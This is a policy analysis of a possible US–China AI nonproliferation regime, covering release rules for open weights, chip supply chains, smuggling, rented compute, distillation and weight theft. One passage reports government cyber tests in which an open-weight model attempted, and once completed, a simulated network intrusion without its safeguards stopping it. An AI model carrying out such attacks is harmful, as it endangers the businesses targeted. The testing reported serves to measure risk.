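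The United States may not be able to forbid the publication of model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. A treaty would not avoid this problem, because American courts apply the Constitution to treaties too. China's government faces no comparable obstacle, so the United States might be the party unable to keep its promise.

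A release rule has two practical advantages where governments can enforce it. Publishing weights is a public act, so each side would notice most breaches without sending inspectors, though too late to undo them. The definition of publication also stays the same as models improve. The rule does not address stolen weights, private transfers to a friendly government, or the misuse of closed models.

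R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one supplier controls a capability or merely sends people to other suppliers. A purely American rule would probably send them elsewhere, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, as Hedlin notes. A joint rule would close off this most obvious alternative.

### The same lines on three models

The table applies each line to a huge open-weight model, a small model that specialises in biology, and a closed model that its developer serves to foreign customers.

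| Model | Training compute | Tested capability | Manner of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huge open-weight model | Applies even if the model is harmless | Applies if testers find the danger before publication | Applies at publication |
| Small biology model | Usually does not apply | Applies only with tests made for such models | Applies only if the rule extends beyond frontier models |
| Closed model served abroad | Applies wherever the customers are | Applies if the model is dangerous, but testers can approve it with safeguards | Depends on whether hosted access counts as release |

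Llama 3.1 405B illustrates the first row. It exceeds the EU's threshold, but Meta published it in July 2024, long before any model had the hacking skills that alarmed Washington. It would probably pass a good test today. An open-weight equivalent of Mythos should fail the same test, but the test would need to happen before publication, because testers who examine the model a week later can only warn people.

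Biology models are the hardest case. They learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to design drugs and enzymes. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, tried to cover them with a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its general one. The American tests of 2026 measure hacking, so they would not cover biology models, and a question-and-answer test makes little sense for a model that produces sequences. University groups also often publish the weights. Any line low enough to cover these models would also cover much ordinary research, and governments might do better to control the sale of synthetic DNA. The gap matters less than it might, though, because the expertise that the four companies disclosed in 2025 was in general models, which the other lines can cover.

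For the closed model, the American order of June 2026 conflicts with Mallaby's bargain. He would offer third countries access to AI in return for their restraint, but the Commerce Department treated that access as subject to licensing. An agreement would have to allow such access explicitly. Hosted access resembles the fuel arrangements that Klyman and Piliero describe, since the customer gets the benefit while the supplier keeps the sensitive technology. But while fresh reactor fuel can't be used as an explosive, a customer can use a hosted model to commit crimes, as the attackers in Mexico did, so the supplier has to keep monitoring how the model is used.

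Renting out chips differs from renting out a model because a customer with enough chips can train its own model. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule to stop buyers from evading chip restrictions by remotely using data centres in third countries. An agreement could reasonably restrict such remote access tightly while placing few limits on hosted models.

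For large general-purpose models, premise 2 looks achievable if governments use the lines together. A compute threshold would pick out models for testing, the tests would identify the dangerous ones, and developers would have to keep those closed. Testing is the weak point, because American and Chinese officials would have to agree on what counts as dangerous and trust each other's results. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* discusses the view of the analyst Paul Triolo, who does not expect talks between the two governments to produce arms control but thinks they could agree on red lines and a way to manage a crisis.

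## Whether advanced chips can be withheld

Premise 3 is that suppliers can withhold advanced chips from those outside the agreement. Most of the evidence comes from the American effort since 2022 to keep such chips from China. China is a far harder target than those a joint regime would have, because it has chip factories, rich technology companies and a government that will pay heavily for substitutes. Few third countries have all three, and no criminal gang does. But a joint regime would also need China's help, which the American controls have never had.

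### From design to data centre

An AI chip combines a processor, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of fast memory that feed it data. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and Epoch AI expects it to ship 5.9 million in 2026, with the combined power of 23 million H100s. Other companies can design them too. Google has its own AI chips, called TPUs, and its partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon design AI chips in China. Nvidia's software is harder to replace than its designs. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, the run failed even with help from Huawei's engineers, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

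Chipmaking equipment would be the hardest part of the supply chain for a newcomer to replace. Chip factories need lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced kind. China is trying to build its own, but Epoch AI does not expect it to succeed until after 2030. McGuire told Mallaby in their Council on Foreign Relations episode that five companies make the vast majority of advanced chipmaking equipment: ASML, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. Every advanced factory needs American technology, and Washington uses this dependence to claim authority over chips that foreign companies make abroad.

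Chinese factories still depend on foreign chipmaking equipment, and China buys large amounts of the less restricted kinds, increasingly through Southeast Asia. In 2025 its equipment imports from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion and those from Singapore reached $5.7 billion, while direct imports from the United States fell by more than a third to about $2 billion. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* also reports that American companies remain a vital source of China's advanced tools.

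Taiwan's TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia and most of its competitors. Samsung and Intel are its nearest rivals, but new capacity takes years to build. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute, which gives the United States more leverage over buyers. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Without ASML's best machines, SMIC has to print fine layers in several passes, which slows production and raises costs.

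The fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory or HBM, is made of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. China's CXMT and the smaller XMC have started production, but their products are about two generations behind. Memory currently limits Chinese output more than any other component.

A packaging plant then joins processor and memory with thousands of tiny wires. TSMC dominates this step as well, and Epoch AI lists packaging, advanced processors and HBM as the three critical components of an AI chip. Chinese companies can do some of this packaging, and Huawei's plans depend on it. SMIC's next process will be only about 20% denser, so Huawei has to fit more silicon into each package to make its chips much faster. Larger packages fail more often, and each failure wastes more parts.

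Data centres are the easiest step for a newcomer, who needs mainly land, electricity and money. But ownership is concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers are the companies a newcomer would struggle most to replace, and none of them is based in the United States or China. Washington can put pressure on them because they use American technology and their governments rely on American protection. Beijing has no comparable leverage, so the two governments would have very unequal power over supply in a joint regime.

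### Who has the compute

Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries received the remaining 18% or so. Epoch AI could track the chips through customs records because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new compute was 78% (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has a larger share of the world's AI chips by number, about 18%, but many of those chips are less powerful.

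Third countries therefore have more compute than China. Some of it is in data centres that American companies own, where Washington can set the terms of use. The rest belongs to foreign governments and companies. A joint regime could limit their future purchases more easily than it could control the chips they already have.

Future chip purchases matter most because total computing capacity is growing so fast. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In November it estimated that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and that capacity for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold. At the 2.6-fold rate, about three-fifths of total capacity is less than a year old, and today's chips would make up only about 15% of the total in two years. Governments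 could therefore cover most of the world's compute within two years by controlling only new sales.

### What China can make

In spring 2026 McGuire estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year, even on generous assumptions. Epoch AI's September estimate is 3.8%, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of its range. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips, a quarter as many as Nvidia, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s.

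McGuire goes further in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, where he writes that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it increased production a hundredfold. This is hard to reconcile with his 4% figure. A hundredfold increase from 4% of Nvidia's output would be four times what Nvidia makes now, so the claim holds only if Nvidia's output grows more than eightfold in a year.

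Even Huawei's present output depends partly on foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of this year's chips will use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Another 750,000 will use a slower type of memory, which suits them mainly to one stage of inference, and only 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects this supply to run out this year.

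With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output of computing power could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to expand from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, but Nvidia's chips are improving too. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and 2.7 times as much computing power for each gigabyte, so its total output is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to shrink to 11 times and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, which would still leave a gap of about 100 times. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home that year, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output.

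Other forecasts leave more room for China to catch up. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It estimates that under looser controls, the United States would have six or seven times as much in 2027. That gap is much smaller than the one between Nvidia's and Huawei's output because Chinese firms also use imported and rented chips. If Washington enforced strict controls on sales, smuggling and rental, the gap would widen to 12 times in 2027. By 2030, it would be 17 times under strict controls if Chinese production grew slowly and 5 times if it grew well. Under looser controls, it would be 3 to 5 times.

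The Chinese government is aiming for fast growth in AI computing capacity. Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that the industry ministry wants 9,800 exaFLOP per second (one exaFLOP is 10^18 operations) by 2030, with planned investment of $532 billion over five years. That capacity would equal about 10 million H100s if both are measured at the same numerical precision. Hart also reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of that model in 2026, so DeepSeek alone would take about half of a year's production.

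### China as a second supplier

Chinese chip production weakens the American attempt to deny compute to China. It also makes China a supplier, so any regime to withhold chips from third countries would need China's consent.

Although 4% of Nvidia's output matters very little to the rivalry between the two powers, it matters a lot to the spread of AI. The 10^27 FLOP run in the earlier example needs about 320,000 chips with the speed of an H100, so Huawei's output this year would on paper be enough for two such runs at once. A third country that bought a tenth of that output could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, in about 33 days. In practice, Huawei's weaker software would slow these runs, and half of this year's chips are poorly suited to training.

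For now, China has few chips to spare. McGuire points out that Chinese AI companies complain of a lack of compute, and they will probably take most of what Huawei can make. That could change by the end of the decade, and a country that could not buy from Nvidia could then buy from Huawei. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, which assumes rapid growth in Chinese memory production, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is only 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but it is close to the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counted worldwide this year.

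By restricting China's access to chipmaking tools and memory, Washington keeps Chinese chip output small and leaves China less to export. But Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his allies argue that tighter controls speed up China's move to self-reliance, and a self-reliant China would not have to follow American rules on exports. Selling China more chips could also undermine nonproliferation. McGuire calculates that 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips, a more powerful successor to the H100, would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies could then use American chips at home and sell Huawei's abroad, unless Beijing had agreed to prevent it.

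### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. Epoch AI relied mainly on public indictments and journalism, and its median is somewhat higher than the estimates by CNAS and *ChinaTalk*, though within their ranges. The estimate counts only chips that physically entered China.

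Trade records support the idea that a large flow of chips reaches China through Malaysia. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' figures for the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, so the gap does not prove smuggling, but $3.2 billion is a large difference for such a specific product.

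The most prominent enforcement case concerns Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them American technology and will probably be refused. The department cited a "significant risk" that the firms would divert advanced chips but did not allege that they had done so, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

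Rhodium Group cites reports that the department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted it, and that the listing then stalled for months. If those reports are right, the obstacle was a lack of political will more than difficulty with detection. A joint regime could face the same problem, since both governments would have to punish their own most valuable companies for breaking its rules.

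Smuggling on this scale also depended on China's size. Hundreds of thousands of chips are useful only to a buyer with large data centres and engineers who can run them, in a country whose authorities will not send the chips back. If Beijing joined an agreement, few other countries would meet all these conditions. A smaller buyer could still get a thousand chips through the same brokers, which is enough to run a frontier model but not to train one.

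### Rented chips

A chip's user does not have to own it or be in the same country. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that a company can build a data centre anywhere and connect to it remotely. In spring 2026 McGuire told Mallaby that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud. Mallaby thought this loophole might be bigger than the controls.

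The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 does much to close the loophole that lets Chinese companies use advanced chips through outside data centres. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers later changes in how a data centre uses its chips. Exporters need licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is, though the rule largely exempts American-owned buyers there. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

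Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would take just over a year to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP and more than a century for one of 10^27. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips to run dozens of copies of a large model, but not enough to train a new frontier model.

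The rule depends on what exporters know about their customers' customers. Mallaby worried that a Chinese developer could rent compute through a front company, and this is still possible under the new licensing requirement. But McGuire pointed out that renting gives the supplier more control than selling, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at once, while an exported chip keeps working. A joint regime might therefore prefer to let third countries rent compute under supervision instead of buying chips.

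### How chips compare with fissile material

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Uranium ore is fairly common, but enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make | Raw materials are common, but the machines and factories are rare |
| Suppliers | More than a dozen countries have enriched uranium | One company makes the most advanced lithography machines, one makes most advanced processors and three make nearly all HBM |
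| Amount that matters | About 25 kg of uranium-235, or 8 kg of plutonium, for one bomb | About 320,000 H100s for a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP, but only a dozen or so to run a large model |
| Ease of hiding | Material for a bomb fits in a suitcase, but the plants that make it are harder to hide | A few chips are easy to hide, but a large training cluster is not |
| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | Several years before better chips outclass them |
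| Replacement | Rarely needed | Needed every few years to stay near the frontier |

Horowitz and Kahn argued in AI Frontiers that nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials found in only a few places, and that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold in the same way. They are right that chips are the closest equivalent and that smuggling has weakened control over them, but they exaggerate the natural scarcity of nuclear materials. Companies mine uranium on several continents. Enriched uranium is scarce because enrichment is difficult and other governments try to stop newcomers from doing it, but Pakistan and North Korea still built enrichment plants. No country outside the existing supply chain has built anything like ASML's best chipmaking machines, so on this point chips are easier to control than uranium.

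A training cluster is also hard to hide. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and draws 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which uses satellite images among other evidence. At the same ratio, a cluster with the computing power of 320,000 H100s would need about 670 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. With Nvidia's newest chips it would need less, but still far more than an ordinary building uses.

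Sales figures support Belfield's point that chips go out of date too fast to stockpile. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the H100, on sale since 2022, already brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue. If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, a stockpile equal to three months of world sales today will equal about six days of sales in three years. A country can keep enough plutonium for a bomb for generations.

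But an ageing stockpile of chips is mainly a problem for someone who wants to stay at the frontier. An old chip does as many operations per second as it did when it was new. If a run of 10^26 FLOP were enough to produce a model that could help make a biological weapon, a cluster that could complete the run today could still do so in 2030, probably with better methods. A nonproliferation agreement is mainly meant to keep others from reaching a fixed level of dangerous capability, and withholding chips is worse at that than at preserving a lead.

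### Whether a temporary hold is enough

Horowitz and Kahn also think the current suppliers' dominance is temporary. In their view, an export cartel works only while its members control something others can't get without them, and Chinese companies have strong reasons to learn to make what they can't buy. Export controls therefore give governments time, and their value depends on how governments use it.

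McGuire answers that the controls become more effective as models need more compute. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough chips of its own to finish a frontier training run in a reasonable time, unless the United States sells it a lot of them. Mallaby told him that the head of a major American AI company had once said the controls only had to slow China for three or four years, because the race would then be over. Mallaby no longer believes this, since businesses and armies need years to put a better model to use. McGuire said the Biden administration had never relied on this argument.

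Withholding advanced chips temporarily is easier to defend as a way to limit the spread of AI than as a way to win a race. If Epoch AI is right that China will not have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, suppliers will keep most of their control over access to chips for several years. That is longer than the two or three years that Schneider expects the dangerous period for software to last, though the danger from biology has no such end point.

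Horowitz and Kahn's point about China also supports a joint regime. If Chinese companies learn to make advanced chips, a cartel without China will no longer be able to withhold them from third countries, but one that includes China still could. With China in the cartel, premise 3 holds for large clusters into the early 2030s, provided that the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also take part. It fails for small numbers of chips, because no plausible system of controls could keep those from a determined buyer.

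## How capable models spread without advanced chips

Premise 4 is that withholding chips limits who has capable models. The nuclear version of this premise is true almost by definition, because nobody can build a bomb without fissile material, and plutonium can't be copied. But a model's weights are a computer file. Once a developer with many chips has trained a model, people with few chips can run a copy or train their own model on its answers. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute.

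### Published weights

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, and on 27 July it published the weights under its own licence. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 immediately beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). An organisation in a third country could therefore get one of the world's best coding models within days of its launch, without training a model itself.

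K3 is much weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports tests that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran before the weights came out. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average. The best American models completed 28.5, and GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, completed 11. The testers also gave K3 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

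But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once someone gives it a way in. Their simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would usually be harder to attack.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depend on the test. On a broad index of ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October, based on the Chinese model GLM-5.3. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four months on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. The institute had measured six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI put DeepSeek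 V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.

All these estimates are under a year, but they don't show whether criminals can already download an equivalent of Mythos. AI models' hacking ability jumped in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lag of six to seven months from mid-October puts GLM-5.3 at the level of mid-March to mid-April, which could be before or after the jump. UK AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

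### Hardware for a copied model

K3 stores most of its weights at four bits, or half a byte, each. The weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 H100s, and running the model takes more memory on top of that. Moonshot recommends using at least 64 chips. That minimum is one five-thousandth of the 320,000 chips in the earlier example of a training run.

K3 also needs less arithmetic than its size suggests. It consists largely of specialised sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so each token uses only about 104 billion weights. At two FLOP per weight, an answer of 1,000 tokens requires about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, which takes one H100 about half a second at 40% utilisation. An operator with enough chips to hold the model can therefore usually serve many users at once.

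Most people cannot afford sixty-four advanced chips. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* cites a Reuters report that most users are unlikely to run the model themselves. A cloud company can run it and sell them access, and Moonshot has no technical means of making that company watch for misuse. Access is cheap. UK AISI estimated that a long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the closed Claude models it tested alongside them.

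The hardware requirement also falls over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. *China's AI Heist*, in Foreign Affairs, describes open-weight models moving rapidly from data centres to laptops and phones. If the trend continues, someone who cannot afford to run K3 in 2026 may be able to run a model of similar general ability in 2027 on a gaming computer, which no export control could keep from criminals.

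### The American dispute over release

The launch of K3 set off an argument in Washington. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, describes a reported White House proposal to ban Chinese open-weight models outright. On 24 July, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter opposing such restrictions.

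The signatories argue that open weights let businesses use a cheap, specialised model for routine work and save expensive frontier models for hard problems. Customers can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to their needs, and avoid dependence on one supplier. Competition also lowers prices and spreads the profits from AI. These benefits are real, though some signatories have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to those who run these models. Even UK AISI, which warns that releasing dangerous models creates a permanent risk, uses open weights for some of its safety research.

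Third countries may have the most to lose from restrictions. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the resources to build a frontier model, and many cannot afford to rely on closed ones. With open weights, they can adapt a strong model to their own languages and laws. Many already use Chinese models, which made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the previous year.

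On security, the companies accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed systems creates single points of failure, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the French research group SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

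Most of the benefits in the letter do not depend on publishing the few models that would fail a danger test. For example, a bank that wants a cheap model to sort documents does not need one that can attack a power station. The defensive argument is harder to reconcile with a release rule, because the models defenders want most are also the most useful to attackers. Governments could give trusted defenders access to closed models, but a small company in a poor country would probably be among the last to get it.

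Anthropic opposes the ban but wants compulsory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* similarly proposes requiring developers to pass safety tests before selling in the American market. This requirement would pressure Moonshot, which wants paying customers abroad. But neither it nor a ban would do much to stop criminals, who could still download the weights from a server in another country. American rules can keep dangerous Chinese models from criminals only if Beijing stops developers from publishing them.

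### Beijing's position

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that the Chinese government could do so. On 17 July, the day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster disagrees with some observers' conclusion that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risks, because Xi's next point was to "ensure security and controllability", and Xi ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and security and has not yet decided how to balance them.

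China has gained a lot from publishing model weights. Webster explains that publishing them has put Chinese technology into products around the world, won attention from investors and engineers, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. It also suits developers who lack the chips to serve many users themselves. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes official support for open weights as a deliberate response to China's shortage of compute. If this is right, American chip controls have encouraged Chinese companies to publish the models that now spread without advanced chips.

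China is nevertheless considering restrictions. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry's talks with AI companies covered both open-weight and closed models, including some not yet public. Cheung and Wang expect a three-tier system in which companies could publish basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive models inside China. Outside China, Özcan and colleagues also favour tiered release.

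On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. The draft also targets the top-ranked general models, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). Only a month earlier, Xi had proposed a Chinese-led community for open-source AI to the BRICS group of emerging economies (Stan, *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs*, 2026).

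According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through an API, where the model stays on the developer's servers. That exemption fits Mallaby's bargain better than the American licensing of hosted models in June did. If Beijing treats publishing weights for anyone to download as an export, China may adopt part of a release rule without any agreement.

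### Distillation

To distil a strong model, a developer sends it many questions and tasks, records the responses, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is efficient because the responses contain worked solutions that the weaker model would otherwise find only through a lot of trial and error, if at all.

Distillation reproduces only part of the stronger model. The developer needs its own fairly capable model to start from, and gains little in areas where it asked no questions or the stronger model refused to answer. The developer therefore still needs chips, but it can avoid much of the work of finding out how to teach a model a skill.

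The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. According to The Decoder, K3's poor hacking results support the accusation. Anthropic's public models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a company that copied their answers would get many examples of good coding and few of hacking. But Moonshot may have concentrated on coding, which would also explain K3's uneven abilities. Rostoum gives more credit to Chinese talent, and mentions that Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon.

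In their July letter, the companies defended distillation as a common technique and asked the government to target unlawful copying specifically. The two are hard to tell apart. A supplier can limit accounts and look for suspicious patterns, but a large business customer also sends millions of requests, and a distiller can spread its requests over many accounts.

This causes a problem for any regime that offers third countries hosted models in return for restraint. The more widely the two powers sell access, the more chances others have to distil the models. A nuclear supplier does not face this risk with reactor fuel, because a customer does not learn how to enrich uranium by burning it. Published weights make distillation easier still, since a developer can query the model on its own machines as often as it likes without anyone noticing.

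### Stolen weights

An intruder or an employee with access can also take a model's weights without the company's consent. The files are small despite the expense of producing them, and K3's would fit on a portable drive.

In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but copies were circulating publicly within about a week. Companies with closed models have more to lose from a leak, and by late 2024 they were investing vast resources in preventing theft, according to Just Security (2024). In the July talks, Chinese officials discussed treating the theft or unauthorised disclosure of AI technology as a national security offence, Quartz (2026) reported.

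A thief gains more from a model's weights than from most industrial secrets. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which then spent years building the plants to enrich uranium. Someone who steals weights has the finished model and needs only the hardware to run it. The company that developed the model can't remotely disable the stolen copy.

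But a thief has reason to keep a stolen model secret, to avoid punishment and to keep others from having it. A stolen model is therefore more likely to reach one government or gang than everyone at once, unless the thief sells or publishes it. Theft is also the hardest route for a joint regime to close, because each government would want stronger security at its own companies but would have reason to keep spying on the other's.

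### Fewer chips for the same ability

A group that cannot copy a model can wait until better algorithms and training data make it possible to train an equally good one with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed falls threefold a year. A model that takes 320,000 chips to train today would take about 107,000 after one year, 36,000 after two and 12,000 after three. A regime that can stop anyone outside it from assembling more than 30,000 chips could then keep outsiders from training such a model for a little over two years.

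The general formula is:

years of delay = log(chips needed today ÷ chips an outsider can get) ÷ log(yearly reduction factor)

The table gives the delay for a model that takes 320,000 chips to train today. All the chips are as fast as an H100, and the training run lasts 90 days.

| Compute needed falls each year | Outsiders can get 30,000 chips | Outsiders can get 3,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.4 years | 6.7 years |
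| Threefold | 2.2 years | 4.3 years |
| Fivefold | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |

If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, making a compute limit ten times tighter delays an outsider by only about two more years, and governments would probably find the tighter limit far harder to enforce. Training for nine months instead of 90 days also helps an outsider as much as a year of better algorithms.

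Evidence on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls is uneven. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and gives it a score of 126 on Epoch's index. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took a fifth as much compute and scores 146. A fivefold reduction over 33 months is about 1.8-fold a year, but the rate for a fixed ability must be higher, because DeepSeek's model is much better than GPT-4. Moonshot says that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of compute as Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025. This figure is the newest and the closest to threefold, but it is a company's description of its own product.

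The compute that developers use to reach similar capability can differ by much more than a year's progress. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scores 147, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3.2, but Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took more than a hundred times as much compute. Under the earlier example's assumptions, Grok 4 would need about 160,000 chips for 90 days and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 1,350. Part of the difference may come from distillation, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. But a limit of 30,000 chips would already be about 20 times too high to prevent a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's.

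The calculation assumes that an outsider has the best methods as soon as they exist, but leading American companies keep many of theirs secret, while Chinese developers reveal more. Moonshot has described many of the techniques behind K3, including one that it says raises training efficiency by about 25% for less than 2% extra cost. A rule against publishing dangerous weights would not stop companies from publishing such methods, so the compute needed would keep falling under a joint regime.

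### What withholding chips can still do

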